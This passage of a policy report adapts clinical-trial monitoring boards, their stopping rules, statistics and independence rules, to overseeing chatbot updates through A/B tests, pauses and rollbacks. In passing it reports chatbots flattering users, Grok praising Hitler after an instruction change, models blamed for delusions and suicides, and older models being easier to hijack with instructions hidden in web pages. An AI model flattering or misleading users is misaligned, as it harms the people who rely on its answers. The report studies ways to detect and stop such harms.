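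Haybittle-Peto is the simplest of these stopping rules. It requires a z-score of 3 at every early look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end, which raises the overall false alarm rate only slightly above 5%. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final look. In a trial with five looks, a z-score of 2.9 at the fourth is too low to stop the trial, but the trial still succeeds if the score then falls to 2.0 at the fifth, where the evidence is weaker.

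The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries assume that the board fixes the number of looks and spaces them evenly. Real boards meet when their members are free, and deaths don't arrive on schedule. In 1983, Lan and DeMets proposed treating the 5% as a budget that the board spends as the data come in. A spending function, α\*(t), states how much of the budget the board may have used once it has a fraction t of the planned data. It starts at zero and reaches the full amount at t = 1. The most popular version imitates O'Brien-Fleming. For the 2.5% that belongs to one direction of effect, it is

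α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed z-score falls below x.

The University of Washington slides apply this to a trial that will end after 200 deaths. The board first looks after 58 deaths, so t is 0.29. It may spend only 0.003 percentage points of the budget at that look, which puts the boundary at 4.00. By the second look, after 110 deaths, it may have spent 0.25 points in total, and the boundary is 2.81. At the final look the boundary is 1.97, just above the 1.96 for a trial with no early looks. The board can add or move a look, as long as the results so far have not influenced the timing.

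The same method would work for an A/B test with a planned size. For a chatbot, t could be the share of planned users who have completed a week with the new version.

### Tests with no planned end

A developer may not know in advance how large a test will become. For example, it might keep a long-term comparison group for as long as that seems useful, with results updated every hour. In such cases, people who run online experiments use always-valid tests, which keep the false alarm rate below 5% no matter how often anyone checks the results or when they stop the test.

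These tests work like a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the two versions differ. If they don't differ, the gambler has no edge, and the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore announce a difference as soon as the gambler has $20. In the test, the gambler's money corresponds to a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a range of possible differences than no difference.

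In a common version for large samples, a z-score counts as significant when its size reaches

√[(1 + 1/k) × (2 ln 20 + ln(1 + k))]

Here k grows in proportion to the number of users, and the developer sets its scale beforehand by guessing how large differences usually are. The threshold is never lower than about 3.03, compared with 1.96 for a single look at the data. A difference of a given size therefore needs at least 2.4 times as many users to cross the threshold. A hospital could rarely recruit that many patients, but a company with hundreds of millions of users often has enough.

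*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) describes another method, developed at Yahoo, that requires a result to be significant at several looks instead of just one. Chance results seldom stay significant that long, so the threshold at each look can be less strict. It still has to be stricter than the usual 5%, since clofibrate's results met that threshold three times.

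### Why harm usually needs less proof

The FDA advises boards to require less evidence to stop a trial because of harm than to stop it because the treatment works. The trial exists to find out whether the treatment helps people. Once the treatment seems to be hurting them, few patients would want to stay in the trial so that researchers can be certain of the harm.

The protocol for one Covid-19 drug trial, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of three treatments, required stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for serious side effects at the first two of its three planned reviews. The reviews were to take place after about a quarter, half and three quarters of the trial. To stop for benefit, the z-score had to reach 4.33 at the first review, 2.96 at the second and 2.36 at the third. To stop for serious side effects, it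 had to reach about 2.37 at any review.

In the Coronary Drug Project, the committee ended one treatment without proof of harm. By February 1973, 19.9% of the men on low-dose estrogen had died, compared with 18.8% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The committee then worked out that for estrogen to come out significantly better by the trial's end in 1974, no more than 1.5% of the surviving men on estrogen could die by then, while 6.4% of those on placebo would have to. That was extremely unlikely, and the estrogen group was also having more blood clots, so the committee stopped the treatment in March.

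Stopping on weak evidence of harm can also be a mistake, because early signs of harm can be as misleading as early signs of benefit. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) describe a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol after heart attacks. Early on, deaths were higher on the drug, by just enough to be significant at the 5% level. The board let the trial continue, and the drug reduced deaths by 15% among the trial's 16,000 patients. If the board had acted on the first figures, doctors might have abandoned a treatment that saves lives.

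The FDA also makes an exception for treatments that seem to cause both benefit and harm, since a board needs fairly precise estimates of both to weigh them. A trial of vesnarinone, a heart failure drug, raised a similar problem. A small earlier trial had suggested that the drug cut deaths by more than half, and patients and cardiologists were enthusiastic. When deaths on the drug began to exceed those on placebo in the larger trial, the board reviewed the data more often but waited for a clear answer. In the end, 292 of 1,275 patients on the higher dose died, compared with 242 of 1,283 on placebo. The result settled the question, but patients kept taking a harmful drug while the board waited.

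Most chatbot updates are easier to judge, because few promise anything like a halving of deaths and users can keep the old version for another week with little harm. A board could reasonably ask for a pause on fairly weak evidence and keep the stricter standard for recommending a full rollback. It would need more care with an update that helps the chatbot respond to suicidal users but seems to make people more dependent on it, because holding back that update could also lead to deaths.

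### When boards depart from their boundaries

In *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), an earlier draft of its advice, the FDA expected boards to usually recommend stopping a trial when the results crossed a boundary, but did not require them to.

CHARM, a set of three linked trials, compared the drug candesartan with placebo in 7,599 people with heart failure. By March 2001, 260 people on the drug and 339 on placebo had died. The p-value was 0.0006, below the stopping boundary of 0.001, but the board recommended continuing. Most patients had not been in the trials for long, no earlier trial had shown that the drug saved lives, and the difference in deaths was not significant on its own in two of the three trials. The members also knew that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate benefits. At the end, 886 people on the drug and 945 on placebo had died, with a p-value of 0.055. If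 the trials had stopped early, the reported reduction in the risk of death would have been 24%, rather than the 9% found in the full trials.

Other boards have recommended stopping before the results reached a boundary. One trial gave beta carotene to smokers and asbestos workers to try to prevent lung cancer, but those who took it had 28% more lung cancer than those who didn't. The results did not meet the trial's stopping criteria, but a large Finnish trial had just found a similar trend. The board recommended ending the treatment, which stopped 21 months early. Similarly, a chatbot board could give weight to another developer's report that a training method had made its model more manipulative.

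Sometimes an apparent difference between groups comes from incomplete or faulty data. In a trial of oxygen therapy for lung disease, far more of the sickest patients seemed to be dying in one arm. The statisticians suspected missing reports and asked every center to update its records. The difference largely disappeared, because two centers had been slow to report deaths. In an A/B test, a logging fault that affects only one version could also create a false difference, so the board should have someone check for such a fault before it acts.

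Canner concluded from the Coronary Drug Project that statistical rules are "at best red flags." A board can therefore override its stopping boundary, but if it set the boundary beforehand, it has to explain why, and outsiders can later judge the explanation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, says researchers should describe their interim analyses and stopping rules in the published results. A developer could include the same information in its release notes.

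### How many users would it take?

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose that in a given week, 15 of every 10,000 people using the old version of a chatbot show signs of a serious crisis, which is close to OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. With the new version, the true figure is 18. Among 500 million weekly users, that increase would mean 150,000 more people showing these signs every week.

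The board looks once and wants a two-sided p-value below 0.001. It also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The standard formula for the number of users needed in each arm is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms, a is the z-score for the chosen p-value (3.291) and b is the z-score for the chosen power (1.282). The first part, (a + b)², comes to 20.90. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0018, the part in square brackets is 0.0032945, and the squared difference is 0.00000009. Dividing one by the other gives about 36,600, and multiplying by 20.90 gives about 765,000 users per arm.

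That calculation assumes the software finds every case and makes no mistakes. The next table shows how the results change when it does make mistakes.

| Detection software | Flagged per 10,000, old version | Flagged per 10,000, new version | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 15.0 | 18.0 | 765,000 |
| Catches 90% of cases, no false flags | 13.5 | 16.2 | 850,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | 23.5 | 26.2 | 1.4 million |
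| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% of other users | 113.4 | 116.0 | 6.6 million |

Missing a tenth of the cases has little effect on how large the test must be, but wrongly flagging 1% of healthy users makes it almost nine times as large. Those false flags outnumber the real cases by more than five to one, and their random variation makes the increase harder to detect.

The largest test in the table is still possible for a product with 500 million weekly users. The arms don't have to be the same size. If the developer gives the new version to a random 1% of users, which is five million people, and compares them with everyone else, the new arm needs only about 3.4 million.

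A larger sample cannot correct for error rates that differ between the two versions. Suppose the new version has a warmer style, people write to it more emotionally, and the software therefore wrongly flags 1.03% of healthy users instead of 1%. That alone adds three flags per 10,000 users, slightly more than the real harm in the example would add. With millions of users, the difference would be highly statistically significant and the board might block a harmless update, so the clinicians' check of flagged conversations would be especially important.

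Very rare harms are even harder to detect. To detect a doubling from one case per million users to two, the formula gives about 63 million users per arm, even if nobody misses or miscounts a case. If everyone else serves as the comparison group, the new arm needs about 44 million, or 9% of users. If software identifies the cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy users, each arm needs more than 500 billion, many times the number of people alive. For harms this rare, a board would have to rely on confirmed cases, such as deaths that families report, and examine them one at a time.

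A developer should not treat "no significant difference" as a sign of safety, because by the same formula a test with 50,000 users per arm would usually miss the increase from 15 to 18. DeMets, Pocock and Julian give the same warning about trials too small to detect harm. A better rule would require the developer to rule out an increase of a stated size before launch, much as the FDA required in the trial of the diet pill Contrave. If the new version is no worse and the software makes no mistakes, about 350,000 users per arm would give a 90% chance of ruling out an increase from 15 to 18 with a 95% confidence interval.

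### Many measures at once

A developer can easily track 50 possible harms. If it tests each one at the 5% level and the measures are independent, a harmless update has a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of measures, which gives 0.1% for each. This is why the worked example uses a p-value threshold of 0.001. At 0.05, the example would need 385,000 users per arm instead of 765,000.

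Repeated checks add to the problem, since the board may examine all 50 measures five times. It could reserve its formal boundaries for four or five serious harms and treat changes in the other measures as leads to investigate. Those leads need confirmation from new data, as the Coronary Drug Project found with another of its drugs, dextrothyroxine.

Mortality was somewhat higher on dextrothyroxine than on placebo, and the committee wanted to know whether the drug was harming only some patients. It searched 48 characteristics recorded at the start. By trial and error, the analysts found a way to divide the men into lower-risk and higher-risk groups so that the drug looked helpful in one and harmful in the other. They did not trust this pattern because they had gone looking for it. The committee waited to see what happened to the surviving men over the next ten months.

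| Group | Period | Died on dextrothyroxine | Died on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Before the split | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Lower risk | Next ten months | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Higher risk | Before the split | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Higher risk | Next ten months | 5.4% | 3.8% |

The apparent benefit vanished in the new data, but the apparent harm continued. The committee voted unanimously to stop the drug in the higher-risk group and by seven to six to stop it in the other.

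A chatbot developer could run the same check without waiting ten months. It could randomly split the users in each arm in half, search one half for worrying patterns among teenagers, night-time users or any other group, and test only those patterns in the other half. With millions of users, each half would still be large enough to detect all but the rarest harms.

### Slow harms

Some harms take months to appear, so frequent early looks waste part of the false alarm budget on data that cannot yet show them. Averaging over the whole period can also hide these harms. If a new version raises the weekly crisis rate from 15 to 18 per 10,000 only in the third month of use, the three-month average rises only to 16. The board should plan a separate comparison for the third month.

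A board needs to watch for early harms as well as late ones, since the heart problems in the Women's Health Initiative hormone trial came in the first year. It could divide the false alarm risk it accepts between two tests, one for the first few weeks and one for later months. A Pocock boundary would suit the early test because it allows quick action, and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would suit the later one.

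Some effects may appear only after the comparison has ended. When the Coronary Drug Project finished, men who had taken niacin had died at about the same rate as men on placebo. Nearly nine years later, researchers traced the participants again, mainly to see whether the estrogen groups were still having more cancer deaths. They found no such excess, but 52.0% of the niacin group had died, compared with 58.2% of the placebo group. Nobody had predicted this difference, and it was one of many comparisons, so it calls for caution. The researchers could find it only because they still knew who had taken which drug, and a developer that deletes its record of who had which version can't make such a check.

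### Harms that nobody is counting

None of these methods would have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the A/B test didn't measure sycophancy. Even if the board had set a perfect boundary for user ratings, it would have seen those ratings improve.

Collecting a large enough sample would not have been hard. OpenAI has not published how much more often the new model flattered people, but suppose the share of flattering answers rose from 10% to 15%. The same formula and strict p-value would then require grading about 1,800 conversations from each version. If the graders caught only 75% of flattering answers and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, that number would rise to about 14,000. Both numbers are far smaller than the millions of users needed to study rare crises. When a harm is common, choosing the right thing to measure is harder than collecting enough data.

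Medical trials partly solve this problem by having staff record serious health problems in every arm, whether or not anyone expected them. Researchers testing a way to prevent breast cancer used these records to discover that it increased cataracts, which they had not foreseen. They told the participants and asked for their consent again. A chatbot board could learn of unexpected problems from complaints and randomly selected transcripts, but someone would have to recognize a pattern in them. The board could also hear about problems from expert testers, who had misgivings before the April update.

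OpenAI has since written that it needs to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing." It also promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, but did not say how strong that evidence must be. Without a rule, OpenAI may again overrule a few uneasy testers the next time the metrics look good.

Under one possible rule, which is this report's own suggestion, each tester would write down any concerns separately before seeing the A/B results. If two or more testers described a similar problem, the rollout would stay at 1% of users for up to a week while the developer tried to measure it.

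For a vague concern, the developer could use a blind comparison. Reviewers who had not tested the model would read 200 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from each version, without knowing which was which. They would pick the answer in each pair that seemed more flattering, or more likely to mislead someone who trusted it. If the versions were equally flattering and misleading, reviewers should pick the new one about 100 times. If they picked it 130 times, the z-score would be 4.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. The prompts would have to include the kinds of personal conversations in which flattery does damage, since algebra questions would probably not reveal a difference.

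The board should also require less evidence from the A/B test for a concern that testers named beforehand. The 0.1% threshold corrects for searching through 50 measures, and the developer did not find this concern by searching, so the board could test it at the ordinary 5% level. Bayesian statistics does this more formally by combining new results with a stated degree of prior belief, so a board that already had reason to suspect harm would need less new evidence to act.

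Testers will sometimes be wrong, and engineers may lose confidence in a team that can delay any launch because it feels uneasy. The board should keep a record of every warning, including those the developer overruled, and note whether later data supported it. After a year or two, the board could use the record to judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserve. If the week passed and neither the blind comparison nor the A/B test supported the concern, the rollout would continue, and the board would keep reporting the measure in case the harm was slow to appear.

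## The power to pause, roll back or speak out

A board can hold a rollout at 1% of users only if the developer agrees. Medical boards also only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. Even so, sponsors seem to defy them openly only rarely, largely because other people would find out.

### Why sponsors listen

*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers the charters of 13 boards, all of them purely advisory. Three charters gave the sponsor a deadline for responding to a recommendation. Only two covered disputes between the board and the people running the trial. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the board stop monitoring and disband, but barred its members from publicly announcing their recommendation or the sponsor's decision. The sample is small and not representative, because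 charters are hard to get. The researchers requested charters from 18 published Covid-19 trials and received four, and they found three others in court records.

Sponsors have stronger reasons to follow a board's recommendations than anything in these charters. A drug company eventually needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug, and the FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation a board makes, even if the side effects behind it were not serious. A company that overruled its board would have to defend that choice to the same agency.

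The company also depends on hospitals. Sponsors or investigators must tell ethics boards about significant new information, including the monitoring board's recommendations. An ethics board can then withdraw its approval, and doctors can refuse to enroll more patients. If the sponsor ignores a warning and a patient is later injured, the warning becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The trial's academic leaders may also publish findings the company would rather keep private, as they did with the halfway results of the diet pill trial LIGHT.

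A chatbot developer faces much less of this pressure. It doesn't need a hospital's cooperation or, for an ordinary update, a regulator's approval. Users can sue and journalists can investigate, but they would first have to learn that the board had objected.

Board members in medicine usually can't speak out, because they sign confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the end of the trial. In *Data monitoring committees*, Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017) ask what members should do if they think the sponsor is misinforming the public. They mention mediation as a possibility but don't settle the question, and in 2021 a board had to answer it within a day.

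### The AstraZeneca vaccine

In early 2021 AstraZeneca was testing its Covid-19 vaccine, developed with the University of Oxford, on about 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. An 11-member monitoring board appointed by NIH, not the company, oversaw this trial and those of the other major Covid-19 vaccines that the US government was supporting.

The board and the company had been arguing about the data for weeks, according to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021). The board first saw an efficacy of 79%, meaning that symptomatic Covid-19 was 79% less common in vaccinated people than in people on placebo. It considered this figure "unstable" because it left out many suspected cases not yet confirmed or ruled out. At a later meeting, newer data gave 75%. The board agreed that the company could have the data, but strongly recommended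 resolving 33 remaining cases, which might bring the figure down to 69%.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported the company's side. The board had approved an analysis of 141 confirmed cases up to February 17 and advised the team to make sure that later cases would not change the result much. The team looked at those cases, decided that their effect was negligible and did not mention them in its announcement. AstraZeneca's March 22 news release, *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021), gave the efficacy as 79%.

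Late that day the board wrote to the company and to federal officials, objecting that AstraZeneca had released the data that were "most favorable for the study as opposed to the most recent and most complete." Within hours the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, announced that the company may have given "an incomplete view of the efficacy data," as CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported. The letter soon leaked to newspapers. AstraZeneca's executives were stunned and complained that nobody had contacted them about the concerns first.

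The company's staff then reviewed 49 more cases in two days, a job that normally takes weeks. Fortune (2021) reported that AstraZeneca announced a revised figure of 76% on Thursday. The University of Oxford (2021) described the new figure as consistent with the first result.

| Data | Efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 |
|---|---|
| Announced March 22, cases up to February 17 | 79% |
| Seen by the board, cases up to March 16 | 75%, possibly as low as 69% |
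| Announced March 25, with 49 more cases | 76% |
| Full results, published later | 74% (95% confidence interval 65% to 81%) |

All these figures fall within the final confidence interval, so the two sides were arguing about a difference too small for the trial to measure. Critics thought the board had done more harm than good. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford, called its behavior "extraordinary." i-Base's *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* accused it of undermining confidence in the vaccine and then getting its own prediction badly wrong. The second charge now looks weak, because the final 74% is within the board's range. The board's complaint about the method was also fair, because a company that picks the older and more favorable of two figures will eventually mislead people, even if the gap is small this time.

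The effect on public trust is harder to judge. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called the announcement an "unforced error" by AstraZeneca but said the vaccine was probably very good. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at Georgetown University, blamed the company and worried that the dispute would make people more suspicious of every Covid-19 vaccine.

The board had no power to make AstraZeneca correct anything. It got a new figure in three days because federal officials also received its letter and were willing to act on it publicly. A board whose letters went only to the company would have had to break its confidentiality agreement or keep quiet. A chatbot board would therefore need a charter that names an outside recipient who could publish its objections. The charter could also require the board to call the company first and give it a day to correct a misleading statement, unless waiting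 would put people in danger.

### What a board could ask a developer to do

A developer can change a chatbot while people are using it, so a board would have more options than stopping or continuing. The times for changing a system prompt and restoring a model come from OpenAI's account of April 2025. The other times are rough estimates.

| Power | Speed | Can the developer undo it? | Main side effects |
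|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rollout at its current share | Minutes to hours | Yes, by resuming | Other users wait for improvements |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Yes | New wording may cause new faults |
| Restore the previous model | About a day | Yes, but users go through another change | Old faults return |
| Disable a feature | Minutes to hours, if it has its own switch | Yes, unless data are lost | People who rely on it lose it suddenly |
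| Restrict the product for minors | Hours if the company already estimates ages, otherwise months | Mostly | The software treats some adults as children |
| Notify users | Hours | No | Alarm, and users learn which version they have |
| Publish a dissent | Hours | No | Less trust in the product, and perhaps in the board |

Pausing a rollout is the mildest of these powers, and it preserves the comparison between the old and new versions because most people still have the old one. It doesn't help people who already have the new version, so if the signs of harm are serious, the board should also ask the developer to move them back.

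A new system prompt is the fastest way to change how a model behaves for everyone who uses a product. It doesn't change the weights, so the underlying tendency remains and may reappear in situations the new instructions don't cover. It may also miss people who use the same model through another company's product, because that company writes its own instructions. New instructions can also do harm quickly. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts after its developer, xAI, changed its instructions. xAI blamed, among other things, a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A board should therefore ask for a result, such as no longer encouraging people to stop their medication, and leave the wording to engineers who can test it.

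To restore an earlier model, the developer must load the old weights onto its servers and move users over gradually so the service isn't overloaded. The old model must also work with anything the developer has changed since, such as search tools or the format of the chatbot's stored memories. Those memories can carry over part of the problem. If the flattering version saved a note that a user's business plan was brilliant, the restored version may read that note and build on it.

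An old version may also have security flaws that the developer has since fixed. For example, it may be easier to trick with instructions hidden in a web page, which is a serious risk if the chatbot can read the user's email. The developer should keep the fallback version patched and rerun the security tests before restoring it.

None of this works for a model with open weights, which anyone can download. The developer can replace the model in its own app and take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. For these models, the board would have to do its work before release.

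Disabling a feature works best if engineers built it with a separate switch. A developer that turns off memory should keep the stored notes so that users can get them back if the alarm was false. Some features can't be switched off separately. A warmer personality, for instance, may come from the same training as better answers to medical questions.

Restricting minors requires knowing who is a minor. Software that estimates age will misclassify some adults, who may then have to prove their age with an ID or a selfie, and some teenagers will still get through. Other teenagers will move to a product with fewer safeguards. Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. It gave them about four weeks' notice and first limited them to two hours a day, which was gentler than cutting them off overnight.

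A notice to users is most useful when people may have acted on bad advice. The developer could tell everyone who had the faulty version that it tended to agree too readily, and suggest that they reconsider any big decision they had discussed with it. The hormone trial's board arranged for participants to be told about the extra heart attacks while the trial continued. However, if the A/B test is still running, the warning will affect what people later report about the new version.

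### When taking something away does harm

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion, and many users had a romantic relationship with theirs. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. That month Luka removed erotic roleplay in Italy and elsewhere. Companions that had been affectionate for months or years began to turn their users down. Some users were so distressed that the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

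Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt their companion had become someone else, and this feeling predicted whether they mourned the old companion and thought less of the new one. In further experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The study shows that the grief was real, but it doesn't show how long the grief lasted or whether users were better off a year later. People who post on a forum about Replika are also likely to be more attached to it than the average user.

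OpenAI caused a similar reaction when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed it as a companion. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. OpenAI then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

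Meanwhile, users and bereaved families had sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o for delusions and suicides. The people most upset about losing a model may include some of those it is harming. A board therefore can't treat protests as proof that the old model was good for people, but it can't dismiss the distress either, since a sudden withdrawal might set off a crisis. If the danger isn't immediate, the developer could announce a date, let people export their conversations, and phase the model out over several weeks.

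OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, so few users could have become attached to it. If OpenAI had waited a year, the same rollback might have felt to some people like losing a friend. This is a strong argument for acting while a new version has reached only 1% of users.

### How much authority should the board have?

A company could promise only to listen to its board's advice, promise to either follow the advice or publicly reject it, or give the board binding power to pause a rollout for a short time. The details below are suggestions, since nobody seems to have published such rules for a consumer chatbot.

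A board that can only advise is the easiest to set up because it needs no new law, and the company remains clearly responsible for its product. Members may also speak more freely knowing that a mistaken suggestion won't block anything. But advisory boards work in medicine partly because regulators, hospitals and doctors back them. Without that backing, a developer under pressure to launch can ignore the board's advice, much as OpenAI overruled its own testers in April 2025.

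The board is harder to ignore if the company must either follow its advice or publicly reject it. Companies listed in Britain have worked under a similar "comply or explain" rule since the 1990s, which requires them to follow a code of corporate governance or explain why they haven't. A chatbot developer might have two working days to answer. It would have to pause the rollout until then, because otherwise the update might reach everyone before the company replied.

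A company that has to reject a recommendation publicly may publish an empty statement, such as that it values the board's input but is confident that users will benefit. To prevent this, the charter could require the company to publish the board's recommendation in full, with the main figures behind it. The company could withhold anything that would expose a user or help an attacker, and the outside recipient of the board's letters could check that it doesn't apply this exception too broadly. If every recommendation may become a headline, though, board members might raise their doubts in private phone calls that leave no record.

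With a binding pause, the board could stop a rollout from expanding for, say, seven days. The pause would end automatically unless two thirds of the members voted to extend it once, for another week. It would not apply to security fixes or to emergency action against ongoing harm. Of the three arrangements, only this one would have let a board make OpenAI wait in April 2025.

The most serious objection to a binding pause is that delay can hurt people too. Suppose an update would reduce the number of users showing signs of a serious crisis from 15 to 12 per 10,000 a week. If the board limits the update to 1% of 500 million users for a week, about 150,000 more people will show those signs than if everyone had received it. That is as bad as letting through an update that adds the same number of cases. The board should therefore consider the expected benefits of an update before pausing it, and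 end the pause early if the concern proves unfounded.

Liability is another problem. If someone dies during a pause that blocked a useful safety improvement, the family might sue the company, the board members or both, and the company could argue that it didn't control the decision. Even members of advisory boards in medicine worry about this. Fleming and colleagues note that trial participants, investors and employees might have reasons to sue, and that several members had been defendants or had to testify in the previous decade. Some contracts require members to cover the sponsor's legal costs. Ellenberg (2012) wrote in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that neither commercial nor government sponsors had dealt with members' liability adequately, and only one of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined expressly offered to protect them.

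Most of the experts Fleming and colleagues convened wanted sponsors to cover members' legal costs unless a court finds gross negligence, willful misconduct or fraud. They also wanted to let members choose their own lawyers. A few feared that such protection would encourage reckless decisions. For a board that can block a launch, the greater danger is probably that unprotected members would avoid blocking anything. The charter should also state that the company remains responsible for the product during a pause.

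Even well-protected members may never dare to use a binding power. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene and using it, and recalls how OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had fired him then left. A later review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, but people invited to join a monitoring board would still remember how it ended.

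A pause should therefore be limited and routine enough that using it doesn't cause a serious conflict with the company. Three of seven members might be able to start a two-day pause, with a majority needed for the full week. The board could also be required to vote before any high-risk update reaches more than 10% of users, so that members can't avoid a decision by staying silent. Pausing four updates in a year and finding a real problem in only one would be a reasonable record.

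A first board might do best with binding power to pause high-risk updates that are still rolling out to users. The company would have to follow the rest of the board's advice or publicly reject it. The company should keep the final decision on removing a long-standing feature or retiring a model. A mistaken pause ends after a week or two, but a mistaken removal can last longer, and Replika's users had to wait more than a month to get their companions back.

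## Keeping members independent of the company that pays

A board's power to pause a launch is of little use if its members are reluctant to displease the company. In medicine, the sponsor usually picks the members, sets their task and pays them. The FDA said in 2006 that boards are therefore rarely, if ever, entirely independent, and it treats independence as a matter of degree. Its advice covers which ties members may have, who may attend their private discussions, and who prepares the figures they see.

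### What the FDA advises

In its 2006 guidance, the FDA recommends that members generally have no ongoing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor, apart from their pay for serving on the board. The FDA's 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors, since someone who works for a rival might gain if the trial fails.

Other conflicts are professional. Doctors who enroll patients in a trial should not sit on its board, because if they knew which arm was doing worse, they might recruit patients differently or watch them more closely. The FDA also warns sponsors against choosing members whose relationships with the investigators or the company's staff could affect their judgment.

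A member can also have an intellectual conflict, meaning strong views about whether the treatment works. In 2006 the FDA wrote that people with such views might not be the best choice, and in the 2024 draft it calls them "usually not appropriate."

The FDA's draft says members should tell each other about any potential conflict that doesn't disqualify them, including service on the boards of related or competing products. It also asks for a charter that explains how the sponsor can remove members or disband the board, and how the sponsor will give the FDA its reasons. This would make it harder for a sponsor to quietly get rid of a board whose findings it dislikes.

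The FDA has become stricter about who attends closed sessions. In 2006 it discouraged sponsors from sending their own staff but did not rule it out, because staff may have useful knowledge, such as why some data are unreliable. If staff did attend, the board was to have the option of meeting without them. Under the draft, only the members and the statistician presenting the analysis should attend.

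The FDA prefers an outside statistician, but its 2006 guidance allows a company employee if secure procedures keep the results from everyone else at the company. The agency also acknowledges there that an outside statistician may feel some of the same pressure, since the sponsor is still the client, as Centocor was in the HA-1A trial.

All of this is advice, and the FDA leaves it to the sponsor to vet the members.

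### The Vioxx trial

Merck launched the VIGOR trial in January 1999, hoping to show that its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) was easier on the digestive system than the older drug naproxen. The trial included 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this type of drug. About half took Vioxx, half took naproxen, and nobody took a placebo. The FDA approved Vioxx in May, while the trial was still running.

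Merck appointed a five-member board to monitor its trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, and chose Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, to chair it. NPR later investigated the board, and its *Timeline* (2007) draws on the board's minutes. In October 1999 the members saw that patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers and less bleeding than those on naproxen. In November they saw that 79 of roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes, "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small." The board voted to continue the trial and to meet again in a month.

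The numbers were small, but chance would rarely produce such a gap. With 4,000 people in each arm, the z-score is about 3.5 and the p-value about 0.0005. The z-score exceeds the Haybittle-Peto threshold of 3 for an early look, and the gap would remain significant even if the board had been checking 50 side effects at once. The trial apparently had no plan for analyzing heart problems, because in December the board had to ask Merck for one.

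At its last meeting, that December, the board learned that the risk of death or serious heart problems was twice as high on Vioxx. It voted again to continue, on the understanding that Merck would plan an analysis of the heart data before the trial ended. Weinblatt drafted the letter to Merck with a Merck statistician.

The board later explained that it could not tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it, as low-dose aspirin does. The trial had no placebo arm, so it could not separate the two. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University objected that there was no good evidence that naproxen protects the heart. The distinction mattered less to patients than to scientists, since patients were at more risk on Vioxx than on naproxen either way. The board could weigh this risk against a benefit, since Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the digestive tract.

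Merck wanted to wait and combine VIGOR's heart data with data from other studies, but Weinblatt insisted on the separate analysis. In February 2000 the two sides agreed to count only heart problems reported by February 10, at least a month before the last patient would leave the trial. NPR reported that Merck proposed the cutoff, but Thomas Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the board set it. Schnitzer was then working with a company that had recently made a deal with Merck.

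Because of the cutoff, the trial's paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* counted 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20, but it kept counting digestive problems for another month. Two of its authors, both Merck employees, knew about the other three heart attacks more than four months before publication. In December 2005 the journal's editors publicly questioned the data and asked for a correction. The authors replied that they had followed a cutoff set in advance and that the paper needed no correction. The editors stood by their request, saying the design had "skewed" the results.

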